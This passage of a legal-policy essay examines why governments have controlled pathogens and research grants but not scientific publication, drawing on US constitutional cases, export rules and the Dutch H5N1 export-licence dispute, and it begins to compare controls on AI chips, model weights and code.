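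These provisions are in some ways gentler than the 2012 policy. They do not list redaction or classification among the remedies, and the U.S. Government states in its summary that the policy is not meant to hinder basic or applied science, or its publication. But one clause refers to information-related measures "required as a condition of funding" without limiting what an agency may require. Agencies could use it to demand anything from a cover letter to a delay in publication, though whether that would be lawful is a separate question.

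The government also considers the risks of information when deciding what to fund. Applicants must consider "informational" risks, and the serious harms that can put an experiment in the banned category include an "information hazard", meaning harm that could come from the knowledge itself. Officials who fear what a paper might reveal can therefore refuse to fund the experiment, leaving no paper to restrict. This is easier to defend in court than censorship, which may partly explain why the government has felt little need to control journals. But it does not help when a scientist has already found something dangerous by accident.

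### Research the policy does not reach

The ban covers only federally funded research, and extending it to other research would take a statute. A company would not violate the policy by using its own money to rebuild an extinct virus, as the horsepox team's sponsor paid a Canadian laboratory to do. An institution that takes no federal money is "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and refusing could count against it if it later applies for federal funding.

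Universities with federal life-science funding must look for risky experiments on their campuses, whoever funds them, and report privately funded cases to their main federal funder every year. But the government only encourages them to stop the privately funded work. Officials will learn from the reports how much of this private research goes on at universities, which would help Congress decide whether to pass a statute. The reports won't cover companies that have never taken a grant.

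Computational work is mostly exempt too, so a team may use federal money to design a new virus with software unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that the government acknowledged the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biological projects. The line between design and construction is easy to apply, and construction creates the infection risk. But a design is information that anyone can copy, and if designing the virus is the hard part, the controls start only after that part is done.

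### Objections and the officials' defense

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research, was among the critics. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He objected that the text did not make clear which it would be.

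Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also pointed out that researchers run experiments because they can't always predict the results. According to Huxiu, she accused the administration of treating scientists as the enemy and of betting that no serious outbreak would occur while it was in office.

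The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports oversight of pathogen research but objected to the breadth of the banned categories. ASM (2026) warned that shutting down this research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research, but he welcomed the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards.

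Hospital specialists were divided over the policy. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California medical center, argued that ending the funding undermined the main defense against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. Vangie Dennis, another consultant, praised the policy's emphasis on oversight and transparency.

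Officials replied that the old rules had been the confusing ones. According to the government's summary, the new policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with a single, clear standard and will restore public trust. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. He also urged scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, including those outside the high-risk categories. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and officials may weigh an experiment's value for new treatments against its possible harm.

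The claim of clarity is the weakest part of this defense. Under the 2012 policy, a tuberculosis researcher could look at a list of 15 agents, see that hers was not there, and go back to work. Now she must judge whether her experiment could seriously harm society, and reasonable experts will disagree about that. The administration chose a test based on consequences, which covers new germs that a list would miss but is hard to apply in advance, and still described it as having the clarity of a list.

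The review panel could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the reasons for its recommendations, which the policy requires it to report on publicly once a year. Until scientists have a body of earlier cases to learn from, the penalties and audits will push them toward caution, because the panel audits only those who say their work is harmless. Some will send doubtful projects to the panel, which could slow it down. Others will choose safer topics, and nobody will be able to count the experiments they decided not to propose.

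The 40 paused projects are better evidence that the critics' fears are realistic. Officials applying a broad definition paused antibody studies that used no pathogens. NIH stopped the projects under the 2025 order, though, so they don't show how the panel will rule.

The policy's effect now depends largely on how agencies interpret it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grantees, gives agencies 90 days to set up the panel and 120 days to issue guidance. The panel is therefore due in the second half of October 2026 and the guidance in the second half of November, though another passage allows 180 days for guidance, which would extend that deadline into January 2027. The suspension stays in force until both the panel and the guidance exist. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused.

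NIH is also rewriting the rules that grew out of Asilomar. In August 2026 it published a draft that would extend them from genetically modified material to all research with biohazards, including natural germs that cause disease in people. Institutions would have to assure NIH in writing that they comply, and NIH would approve these assurances for four years at a time, according to an NIH comparison table (2026). Compliance would remain a condition of NIH funding. The agency is taking comments on the draft until October 19.

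## Whether a grant can restrict publication

Federal agencies use grants to decide which experiments scientists may do with public money, and they could try to use them to decide what scientists may publish. The most direct way is a prepublication review clause, which requires a scientist to send each manuscript to the agency and wait for approval. Kraemer and Gostin cited research suggesting that agencies put such clauses in their contracts fairly regularly. Many universities refuse to sign them, partly because of constitutional law and partly because of a side effect of the export rules.

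### Why money reaches experiments more easily than papers

An experiment with a dangerous virus needs a secure laboratory, animals and trained staff. If the government won't pay for these, a university virologist may have no way to do the work, but writing up the results costs her almost nothing. By the time she has a manuscript, the agency has usually paid out most of the grant, and its main remaining threat is to refuse her another.

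An agency can specify which experiments its money pays for, but a researcher uses what she learned from one grant in her lectures, her other projects and her conversations with students. To keep a result secret, the agency has to control what she says outside the work it funded, and courts are especially suspicious of such restrictions.

Federal policy has also pushed scientists to publish more. In February 2013, the White House proposed that universities screen their own dual-use research. The same day, it told the larger research agencies to plan for wider public access to the results they fund. The law professor Vickie Williams, in *Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern, Public Health and Safety*, thought this push for openness made it harder for the administration to protect dangerous findings.

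### Three rulings on what a grant may demand

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it was free not to offer. But the government may also decide what it wants to fund, and it has to be able to hold recipients to that. The Supreme Court has often split closely over particular conditions, and Williams considered it extremely difficult to predict whether any given one would survive.

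In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, five to four, HHS rules that barred clinic staff from counseling patients about abortion, or referring them for one, in any project that received federal family planning money. The Court reasoned that the government was only making sure its money went to the program it had chosen to fund, because a clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate program with other funding.

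An agency could defend a prepublication review clause on the same grounds, since it would cover only research the agency paid for. But a scientist can't set up a separate program where she is free to announce the same result. The Court also made an exception for universities. It described them as a traditional sphere of free expression, where the government's power to control speech through funding is "restricted by the vagueness and overbreadth doctrines of the First Amendment." A condition is vague if recipients can't tell what it forbids, and overbroad if it forbids much more speech than the government has good reason to restrict.

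A federal trial court relied on that exception later the same year in *Board of Trustees of Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991). NIH had offered a contract for research on an artificial heart, on condition that the researchers get its approval before they published or publicly discussed preliminary results. Stanford objected to the clause, so NIH gave the work to another university, and Stanford sued. The judge held that the clause was unconstitutional and ordered NIH to give Stanford the contract without it.

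The judge's reasons would apply to almost any prepublication review clause in a university grant. Stanford's clause stopped its researchers from discussing their heart research in any setting, so, unlike the clinics in *Rust*, they had nowhere else to speak freely. He also noted that government money supports almost every large undertaking in modern life, and he thought the threat to free speech would be enormous if officials could attach such a clause to all of it.

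But this was only a trial judge's ruling, and NIH had a weak reason for secrecy. It said early results might give heart patients unwarranted hope, which the judge called "a strange and attenuated way of protecting health and safety." Williams suggested that a judge might be less skeptical of an agency that feared the misuse of a dangerous pathogen, and cited the 1979 order against *The Progressive* as an example of how judges can react to catastrophic risk.

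The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight AIDS abroad to have "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking." The groups objected partly because they would have had to limit what they said in publications and at conferences that the government had not paid for. The Court struck down the requirement, six to two. It held that the government may define the program it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. The requirement did control that speech, because a group can't hold an official belief only while it works on the funded project.

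Under this ruling, an agency would probably lose if it demanded approval of everything a grantee wrote, including papers from privately funded work. The ruling doesn't settle who controls the results of the funded project itself, so the *Stanford* case is still the closest precedent. In 2020, in a sequel to the 2013 case, the Court held that foreign organizations working abroad cannot claim this protection. An agency may be freer, then, to put a publication clause in a grant to a foreign laboratory, such as the one in Rotterdam that did one of the H5N1 experiments, than in a grant to an American university.

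The timing of an agency's terms also matters. In 1998 the Supreme Court let the National Endowment for the Arts consider "general standards of decency" when it chose which artists to fund, because a funder has wide latitude to set its priorities. Williams thought the case would have been very different if the endowment had paid for a work, looked at it and then forbidden the artist to show it. She compared this to an agency that tries to block a paper after funding the research.

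The three rulings make a general approval requirement in a university grant hard to defend. An agency would have a better chance of defending a narrow clause, written before the award, that covered one kind of result and set a clear standard and a short deadline for withholding it. No case in the legal commentary on dual-use research has tested such a clause for a pathogen experiment, and Williams doubted that officials could easily write one precise enough.

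### Directive 189

National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Pentagon's 2002 draft rule contradicted, also tells agencies not to restrict fundamental research in this way. President Reagan signed it in 1985, after officials had worried for several years that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American research. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to industrial or proprietary work.

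Under the directive, classification is the only way to keep such research secret, and an agency should decide whether to classify before it awards the money. Unless a statute allows it, the agency may not restrict how scientists conduct or report the unclassified research it funds, for example by insisting on approving their papers.

Classification suits biology poorly because it would exclude most graduate students and foreign researchers from the project. Williams expected secrecy to drive such research to other countries and private funders, where the government would have almost no control over it and might not learn the results. Officials who follow the directive therefore have a strong reason to leave a worrying project unclassified or not to fund it.

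The directive still appears to be in force. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters, that it remained government policy. The July 2026 policy on dangerous research lists four earlier policies it replaces, and the directive is not among them. Under that policy, existing guidance also stays in effect unless the policy expressly changes it.

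However, a president can withdraw a directive without congressional approval, and universities could not easily enforce it in court. In August 2026, a White House science and technology strategy called for new ways to safeguard American research (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

Recent restrictions on fundamental research have mostly concerned whom scientists work with. Congress has barred the Defense Department from funding fundamental research that universities do with foreign institutions on a department list. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026), a legal analysis, counts 130 institutions on the list, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. On August 17, 2026, the department ordered universities to audit their foreign collaborations and report by the end of the month.

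The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most fields of science, plans a similar ban. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) reports that the NSF announced the ban in a July letter and intends to apply it in the fiscal year that began on October 1. The Defense Department's ban fits the directive's exception for statutes. The NSF ban is harder to reconcile with the directive unless a statute already authorizes it, because the directive covers conducting research as well as reporting it.

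These rules can affect who co-authors a paper without restricting its contents. NIH's *Reminder* (2026), a notice sent to grantees in May, explains that most co-authorship with a foreign researcher counts as a "foreign component" of the grant. NIH describes this definition as longstanding. If the funding announcement did not allow foreign components, papers from the project generally should not have foreign co-authors.

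### The export control trap

If a university agrees to let the government review its papers, its research can also become subject to the export laws.

The Commerce Department's export rules control both physical items and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Many dangerous pathogens are controlled items, so a company may need a license to send a foreign laboratory a detailed production method for one of them, just as it would to ship the pathogen.

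The law also treats a conversation within the United States as an export if a researcher explains controlled technology to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. This is called a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the colleague's home country. American laboratories employ many foreign students and postdoctoral researchers, so a university that had to apply this rule to all its science would need to know what each of them was allowed to hear.

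Most universities don't need an export license to publish their research, because of the fundamental research exemption. Export rules don't apply to the results of research that scientists intend to publish, as long as they haven't accepted restrictions on publishing for proprietary or national security reasons. The exemption covers information but not materials, so exporting a vial of virus may still require a license.

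A grant clause meant to delay journal articles can also restrict what researchers share within their own lab. Suppose a microbiologist signs a grant that lets the agency block her papers on security grounds. Because she is no longer free to publish, her results lose the exemption. She has to check whether they count as controlled technology and whether anyone in her group comes from a country for which the Commerce Department requires a license. If both are true, she needs a license before she can show that person the data at a lab meeting. She could wait for the license, keep the person off the project, or ignore the rule and risk a criminal penalty.

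Losing the exemption doesn't always mean a project needs a license, because much biological information isn't sensitive enough to require one for people from most countries. The exemption also returns once the agency lifts its restrictions, and a sponsor can briefly review a paper to protect a patent or its own confidential data without affecting the exemption. The rules are more lenient when researchers voluntarily submit a paper for government review, which suits requests like the one HHS made about H5N1. The State Department's separate rules on military technology are stricter, and university research can lose the exemption under them if the government funds it and attaches specific controls on access to the results or on sharing them.

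Universities have responded by refusing the clauses. Their policies usually also cite other reasons, such as a doctoral student's need to publish a thesis and a commitment to open research. Some have set up separate institutions for classified research, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which is away from its main campus. When a university refuses a clause, the agency can drop it, negotiate, or give the money to someone else, as NIH did when Stanford objected.

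Universities' refusal to accept review clauses is part of the political resistance that may have kept publication free of controls, but it also has a legal cause. A university that accepted such a clause would have to screen its own staff, which is costly, and could break the law by accident. It therefore has a reason to refuse even if its scientists are willing to let an official read their papers.

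### The 2026 policy's clauses on information

The July 2026 policy does not require scientists to get approval before they publish, but several of its provisions affect how they share information. Whether those provisions are legal depends largely on how agencies interpret them.

The requirement that authors make a statement in a cover letter, if a journal asks for one, looks like an ordinary grant term. Authors must state facts about their own project, much as journals already ask them to disclose who paid for it, and no official gets a say in whether the paper appears.

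Risk mitigation plans are less straightforward because they may include "disclosure to journal publishers ahead of manuscript submission, and other information sharing management." On a narrow reading, the scientist only has to warn an editor before submitting a sensitive paper. She agrees to this before accepting the grant, it covers only the funded project, and she can still publish whatever she likes. The fundamental research exemption should still apply, because notifying an editor does not restrict publication.

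But the rest of the phrase has no clear limit, and an agency could read "information sharing management" to include a delay, a redaction or a right of approval. A plan that required approval would closely resemble the clause in the *Stanford* case. It could also remove the exemption and trigger the export rules, which the policy leaves in force.

A scientist could make a stronger challenge if the agency added the restriction later. The university committee that oversees a project must evaluate the plan at least once a year and may change it with the agency's approval. If the committee and agency rewrote a plan because an experiment produced an alarming result, the scientist would be in much the same position as the artist whose funder forbids her to show a finished work.

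Under the provision most open to legal challenge, any institution that receives federal life-science money "will avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the safety and security of research. The duty covers the whole institution, not just funded projects, and the policy doesn't define what would compromise national security. If the government applied the provision to scientific papers, a university might have to hold back a privately funded article because of an unrelated federal grant. That would be hard to defend after the 2013 ruling, and the provision's vagueness would be a further problem under the exception for universities in *Rust*.

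The provision probably has a more innocent meaning. It comes at the end of a paragraph about how institutions find and report risky work, and it also lists business secrets and personal information. The U.S. Government uses almost the same list for what the review panel must leave out of its annual public report. The drafters may have been thinking of security plans and committee records, which universities have little reason to publish anyway. But a cautious university lawyer can't rely on this reading when the penalties are so heavy.

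The duty to report privately funded experiments resembles a feature of the proposed oversight rules for universities that Williams objected to in 2013. The rules applied to covered research regardless of who funded it. She argued that the government was placing a condition on the recipient and not just on the project, which the Supreme Court had recently said it could not do with speech.

Her argument is weaker against a duty to report experiments. In 2006 the Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities that kept military recruiters off their campuses. According to Kraemer and Gostin, the Court said the law neither denied universities the right to speak nor required them to say anything. The government can probably use the same reasoning to defend a rule about which experiments a campus does, but not one about which papers its scientists publish.

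The government might also refuse to fund an experiment because the resulting knowledge could cause harm. The 1998 arts ruling gives a funder wide discretion over what it supports, and a scientist who doesn't get a grant can still say what she thinks about the virus. But the Court also said that the government may not use subsidies to penalize disfavored views, and Williams thought that rejecting an otherwise qualified applicant because officials found her ideas dangerous would be a clear violation. A refusal based on the danger of the virus would be much easier to defend than one based on what readers might learn from the research.

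The vague wording that critics complained about is only a practical problem for most of the policy, because no one has a constitutional right to a grant for a particular experiment. It becomes a constitutional problem if an agency uses the same wording to control papers from a university.

The guidance NIH is due to issue should show which reading the agency prefers, in particular whether a risk mitigation plan requires a scientist to notify someone before publishing or to wait for permission. Universities will probably accept a duty to notify. If NIH requires permission, a university could object to the clause before signing, as Stanford did, and ask a court to order the award without it.

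## Other explanations, and cases where publication was controlled

In March 2013, after the H5N1 dispute, the Congressional Research Service set out options for Congress that included requiring federal review of worrying papers before publication and licensing the scientists allowed to see the results. Neither became law. A broad ban on publishing dangerous biology would probably fail in an American court under the First Amendment, and scientists would fight it, but there are at least four other possible explanations for why Congress left journals alone.

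### Four rival explanations

Lawmakers may control whatever the last attacker used. This would explain the 1996 and 2002 rules on pathogens, which followed Harris's purchase of plague bacteria and the anthrax mailings. It doesn't explain 2012, when the alarm was about two manuscripts but the government responded with a rule on grants. It partly fits 2026. The Trump administration blames COVID-19 on a laboratory leak, so we would expect controls on laboratories, but the government limited what it would fund.

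The best evidence for this explanation is the Senate's unanimous vote to restrict bomb-making instructions after the Oklahoma City bombing. The bombing had drawn attention to such instructions, and no biological attack has done that.

Officials may also have thought a national ban would be pointless, because scientists can publish in foreign journals or on preprint servers, which post papers before peer review. That reasoning would have led them to leave publication alone in all four years. They ran into the problem in 2012, when one experiment had taken place in the Netherlands and one journal was British. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers.

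But officials have accepted other controls that stop at the border. The 2026 policy does not prevent a foreign government from paying for the same experiments, and the instructions that the Senate voted to restrict in 1995 were on the internet. The argument about borders also applies better to journals than to authors, because Congress could punish an American for publishing a paper in a British journal even though it can't punish the journal's editor.

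Governments may also act only after people have been hurt, and investigators have not traced any known biological attack to a published paper. This would explain the law that followed the anthrax letters and, if the administration is right about the cause of COVID-19, the 2026 policy. It does not easily explain the 1996 law, since Harris hurt nobody, although the deaths in Oklahoma City had made Congress more willing to pass any law against terrorism. Nor does it easily explain the funding rule of 2012 and the pause of 2014, neither of which followed an illness.

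Victims would not necessarily have led to a ban, either. Criminals had apparently used bomb manuals, and Congress still stopped short of banning them.

The last rival explanation is that agencies use the powers they already have, because new ones take years to get. HHS had no authority over publishers in 2012, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but it controlled grants. The 2026 policy is also a rule about federal money, and the officials who wrote it acknowledged that going further would take a statute. This explanation does not fit 1996 and 2002 well, when Congress created new powers over pathogens. It also suggests that HHS would have classified the H5N1 papers, since its secretary had held the power to classify for a decade, but it did not.

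The existing-powers explanation is hard to separate from the legal one. Congress had never given HHS power over journals, and this may be partly because of doubts about whether such a power would survive in court.

In the table below, an explanation fits a response if it predicts both the rule the government adopted and the lack of a rule on publication. It partly fits if it predicts only one of these, and fails if it predicts neither. The last column lists the best evidence that the explanation influenced a decision.

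| Explanation | 1996 | 2002 | 2012 | 2026 | Best evidence from a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers control what the attacker used | Fits | Fits | Fails | Partly | The Senate's 1995 vote on bomb instructions |
| A national ban can't stop global publishing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | HHS dropped its plan for vetted readers |
| No attack has come from a paper | Partly | Fits | Partly | Fits, if a laboratory leak caused COVID-19 | None found |
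| Agencies use powers they already hold | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fits | The 2026 policy's footnote on needing a statute |
| The First Amendment blocks a ban | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | The Justice Department's advice on the bomb-making law |

The First Amendment and the argument about borders get the same scores because both predict only that publication will escape control. Neither explains why the government controlled pathogens in one decade and grants in another. Lawmakers' focus on what the attacker used explains the first two responses, and agencies' reliance on existing powers explains most of the last two. Together, these two explanations have the most trouble accounting for officials' decision in 2011 to ask the journals for redactions instead of classifying the papers.

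### Why scientists sometimes won

Scientists objected to the select agent rules, the 2014 funding pause and the 2026 ban, but the government imposed all three. Their resistance therefore can't by itself explain why only publication was left uncontrolled.

Their two clearest successes both concerned publication. The Pentagon withdrew its 2002 draft rule on reviewing papers, which contradicted a presidential directive. HHS withdrew its request to redact the H5N1 papers, a request that depended on the journals' cooperation.

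More scientists may also resist controls on publication than controls on pathogens, because only a few hundred institutions hold select agents, whereas a rule on papers could affect anyone who publishes. That would help explain the strong reaction in 2002, when the Pentagon's draft threatened researchers in every field the Pentagon funds.

Dutch scientists also protested against controls on publication, but their government already had a law that it could use.

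### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government had licensed Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam to work with genetically modified viruses, but that license covered only the safety of workers and the environment. According to van der Bruggen's presentation on the Dutch case, *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), the American debate over Fouchier's results surprised the government. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that many officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper outright but lacked the legal means.

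They turned to export controls. A 2009 European Union regulation required a license to send certain goods and technology with both civil and military uses out of the EU. The list included H5N1 and the technology for producing it. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time any European government had required an export license before a scientist could submit a manuscript to an international journal.

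Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for the licenses, defended the decision at a hearing on March 8, 2012. The transcript is in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a record of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Bleker said that sending the paper to *Science* in the United States was an export. For the time being, he would also treat publication in a Dutch or European journal as an export, because readers elsewhere could see it. He said he had discussed this with his German and British counterparts and that opinions differed.

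Henk Jan Ormel, a member of parliament, said that by this reasoning a scientist would need a license to publish in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a local newspaper. Bleker conceded that export rules could not prevent every scientific publication, but he was applying them to this one because H5N1 was on the list.

The maximum penalty for exporting without a license was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier at first said he did not need a license, then applied for one under protest. The Dutch government granted it on April 27, after a closed meeting with scientists and security experts. Its reasons included the NSABB's new advice to publish and the US government's decision to follow it, so it is unclear whether the Dutch would have refused if the US had still wanted redactions.

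#### What the courts decided

Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. It relied on two exceptions in the regulation, for information already in the public domain and for "basic scientific research". On September 20, 2013, a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. The court found that the team had gone beyond known methods by identifying the particular genetic changes that let the virus spread, and that *Science* would probably not have wanted to publish results that were already known. It also held that making an airborne H5N1 virus was a practical goal, so the work did not meet the definition of basic research.

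The court read the exceptions narrowly because the regulation's priority was to prevent the spread of weapons. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every country to have controls for that purpose, and the court thought that letting scientists classify their own work as basic would undermine those controls. Fouchier told CIDRAP News that the issue had gone "way beyond scientific argument and sensible reasoning" (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*).

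The ruling would have left the public-domain exception with little use for scientists, because journals rarely publish results that are not new.

In 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside without deciding whether the export rules applied to the paper. Fouchier had received his license, so he had suffered no damage and no longer had a legal interest in the case. Accounts of the appeal court's decision give different dates, from June 18 to July 15.

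The Dutch government concluded that its licensing system still applied. In October 2015 ministers told parliament that researchers still had to check whether they needed a license before publishing, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)* (2015). Van der Bruggen and Enemark both thought the legal basis remained unclear. The only Dutch judgment on the merits no longer stands, and it concerned a scientist whom the government had allowed to publish.

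#### What made the license possible

Differences between the Dutch and US constitutions explain only part of the contrast between the two countries. The Dutch constitution also states that nobody needs prior permission to publish thoughts or opinions in print. But Dutch judges may not strike down an act of parliament for violating the constitution, and the license requirement came from an EU regulation. In Enemark's account, the lawyers argued about the regulation's exceptions, not free speech.

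The wording of the export rules mattered at least as much. The American list of controlled technology also covered H5N1, and both teams sent their manuscripts abroad, Fouchier to the United States and Kawaoka to Britain. The American exemption for fundamental research depends on whether scientists intend to publish and are free to do so, while the European exception depended on whether the research had a practical aim. Kawaoka's plan to publish therefore helped exempt his paper from the American rules, while the court in Haarlem treated Fouchier's plan to publish as evidence against him.

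The American exemption is a regulation, so the Commerce Department could in principle narrow it. A scientist who then needed a license to publish could challenge the requirement as a prior restraint, so the First Amendment probably helps keep the exemption broad. But the exemption also reflects the policy of openness in Reagan's 1985 directive, and no one has tested which matters more.

The Dutch case weakens the idea that global publishing makes national control impossible. The government had no authority over *Science*, but it could send Fouchier to prison. It also acted even though there had been no attack. At the March hearing, the security minister said terrorists probably could not make such a weapon with the knowledge then available.

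Still, the license controlled only part of the information. Fouchier had already described his results in Malta, and when Ormel asked whether that talk had broken the law, Bleker could not say. The Dutch had no control over Kawaoka's paper either. European virologists complained in a letter (ESV 2015) that it appeared on May 2 while Fouchier's had to wait until June 22.

Bleker also revealed that, before the WHO meeting in February, the government had licensed disclosure of the results to only 19 people, identified by name and position. A Dutch official supervised the meeting, and when it ended, participants had to return any information they had received. HHS found this kind of restricted access unworkable for the published papers. It worked for a single meeting in one room, which is much easier than keeping a secret among the roughly 1,000 experts with whom Fouchier thought he could have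 shared his findings.

Enemark wanted to turn this sort of permission into a regular procedure. He objected that a government faced with a dangerous paper could only allow full publication or refuse it. He proposed letting it license the scientist to send the findings to named people outside the EU, after a journal's reviewers had checked the quality of the findings. He admitted that recipients could pass the findings on, but thought that keeping them out of major journals would still prevent some, and possibly most, of the sharing. The scientists would lose much of the career benefit of publishing, so he suggested that governments offer them more job security.

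### Nuclear secrets and patent applications

The United States does restrict some information that private citizens work out for themselves. The Atomic Energy Act, which Judge Warren relied on when he stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article, makes data on the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. Congress evidently did not think the First Amendment ruled out such a law, though no higher court has ruled on whether it can be enforced against a publisher.

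The law was practical because the government dominated the field. When Congress passed the first version in 1946, the government had just built the nuclear industry in secret. It controlled the factories and the fissile material, and most of the people who knew how to design a bomb had worked for it. According to a National Academies summary of a 2012 workshop, the rules for sensitive research date from a time when only a small, select group had the information and the main enemies were states.

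Biologists have never worked under a secrecy law like the one for nuclear research. Such a law would have to bind university scientists who have never held a clearance and who often learn that a result is dangerous only after discussing it with colleagues. Even nuclear secrecy weakened once outsiders could work out the secrets themselves, as the government found in 1979.

Patent law can impose secrecy on private inventors who have no connection to the government. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defense agencies any application whose disclosure might harm national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would do so, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up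 to two years. Inventors who obey can claim compensation for the damage the order causes.

A patent secrecy order tells a private citizen not to publish, which officials have never told a biologist submitting a paper to a journal. The government can issue these orders because inventors must describe their inventions in detail to a single office to get a patent, which only the government can grant. Scientists can choose among thousands of journals and don't need anything from the government when they submit a paper.

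Scientists can also easily avoid the secrecy orders, which apply only to inventions in patent applications. A scientist who posts her method online without applying for a patent breaks no order. Inventors put up with the system to get a monopoly, but most scientists want readers and would have little reason to submit a paper to an office that might keep it secret.

The closest thing in biology to the patent office is a funding agency, where scientists also describe their work in detail, in this case to ask for money. In 2015, Dutch ministers told parliament that their license decisions weighed much the same considerations as American agencies now weighed before awarding a grant. American officials can weigh these considerations before the experiment, while the Dutch did so when the manuscript was ready.

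### How much weight each cause can bear

The pathogen rules of 1996 and 2002 are very weak evidence for the First Amendment explanation, because Congress would almost certainly have started with pathogens even if it had been free to censor journals.

The most important cause in 2012 and 2026 was probably that agencies already controlled the grants. Nuclear secrecy, patent orders and the Dutch license suggest that governments restrict information where they have a practical way to do it. They may own the field, or they may know who has the information and be able to withhold something that person needs. Officials had neither advantage with American biology journals, but they could influence the experiments through grants.

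The First Amendment probably mattered most when officials wanted to keep particular results out of print, as HHS did with the milk paper in 2005 and the H5N1 papers in 2011. It helps explain why HHS made requests that the journals could refuse, and perhaps why the United States had no licensing rule like the one the Dutch used. It can't explain why HHS didn't classify the H5N1 papers, though it had the power to. The more likely reason is that classification would have kept the results from the flu researchers who needed them.

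Global publishing made it harder to share the details only with selected readers, but it would not have stopped a government from punishing its own scientists. Resistance from scientists seems to have mattered most when officials needed their cooperation.

The lack of an attack based on a paper is the hardest cause to assess, because there is no period with such an attack to compare. Congress has never passed a ban on publication, so no court has ruled on one, and nobody can be sure whether lawmakers expected to lose in court or saw no need to try. An attack traced to a published method would help settle this. If Congress responded with a broad ban, that would suggest it had left journals alone mainly because nobody had been hurt. The legal explanation would look much stronger if Congress again passed a law that punished only people who knew of a planned crime or intended one.

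## Which parts of AI can be controlled like materials, and which are closer to speech

An AI developer buys or rents specialized chips, uses them to train a model, and then sells access to the model or publishes it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Officials can count and license some of what a developer has, much as they do with vials of plague bacteria, but other parts are more like a journal article, which anyone can copy and which the First Amendment protects.

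### From chips to research papers

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a thief can't turn one stolen chip into many, the way he could grow a culture from a few stolen cells. Training a leading model also takes too many chips to hide easily. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would need almost four months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2025 export rule on AI models. Officials can step in when someone exports chips, builds a data center or rents out computing power. Companies would have almost no free speech argument against such controls, because owning a chip isn't a form of expression.

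Weights that a developer keeps private are harder to guard. At two bytes each, 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would reveal a missing vial. But only a few companies hold the most capable models, and they have commercial reasons to keep the weights secret. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report who possessed the weights and how they were protected, a light version of registration for select agents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company would struggle to present a security rule as censorship, because it does not want to publish the weights.

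A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. Running the model is an activity, so a rule could require the developer to check who its customers are, keep records or refuse certain requests. The developer can also withdraw the model. The strength of a speech claim depends on the rule. A requirement to verify customers' identities would be fairly easy to defend, while a list of subjects the model may not discuss would be much harder.

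Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write to train and run a model. People can read and copy it, and courts have recognized it as a form of expression.

Anyone can download published weights, usually called open weights. The developer can't recall them or see what people do with them, so a rule on the developer is useful only before release. A paper on a training method raises the same problem as a paper on altering a virus, and its author would have a very strong speech claim.

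| Asset or output | Closest category | Where a rule could apply | Can officials count it? | How easily can people copy it? | Speech claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Material | Export, construction, rental | Yes | They can't | Very weak |
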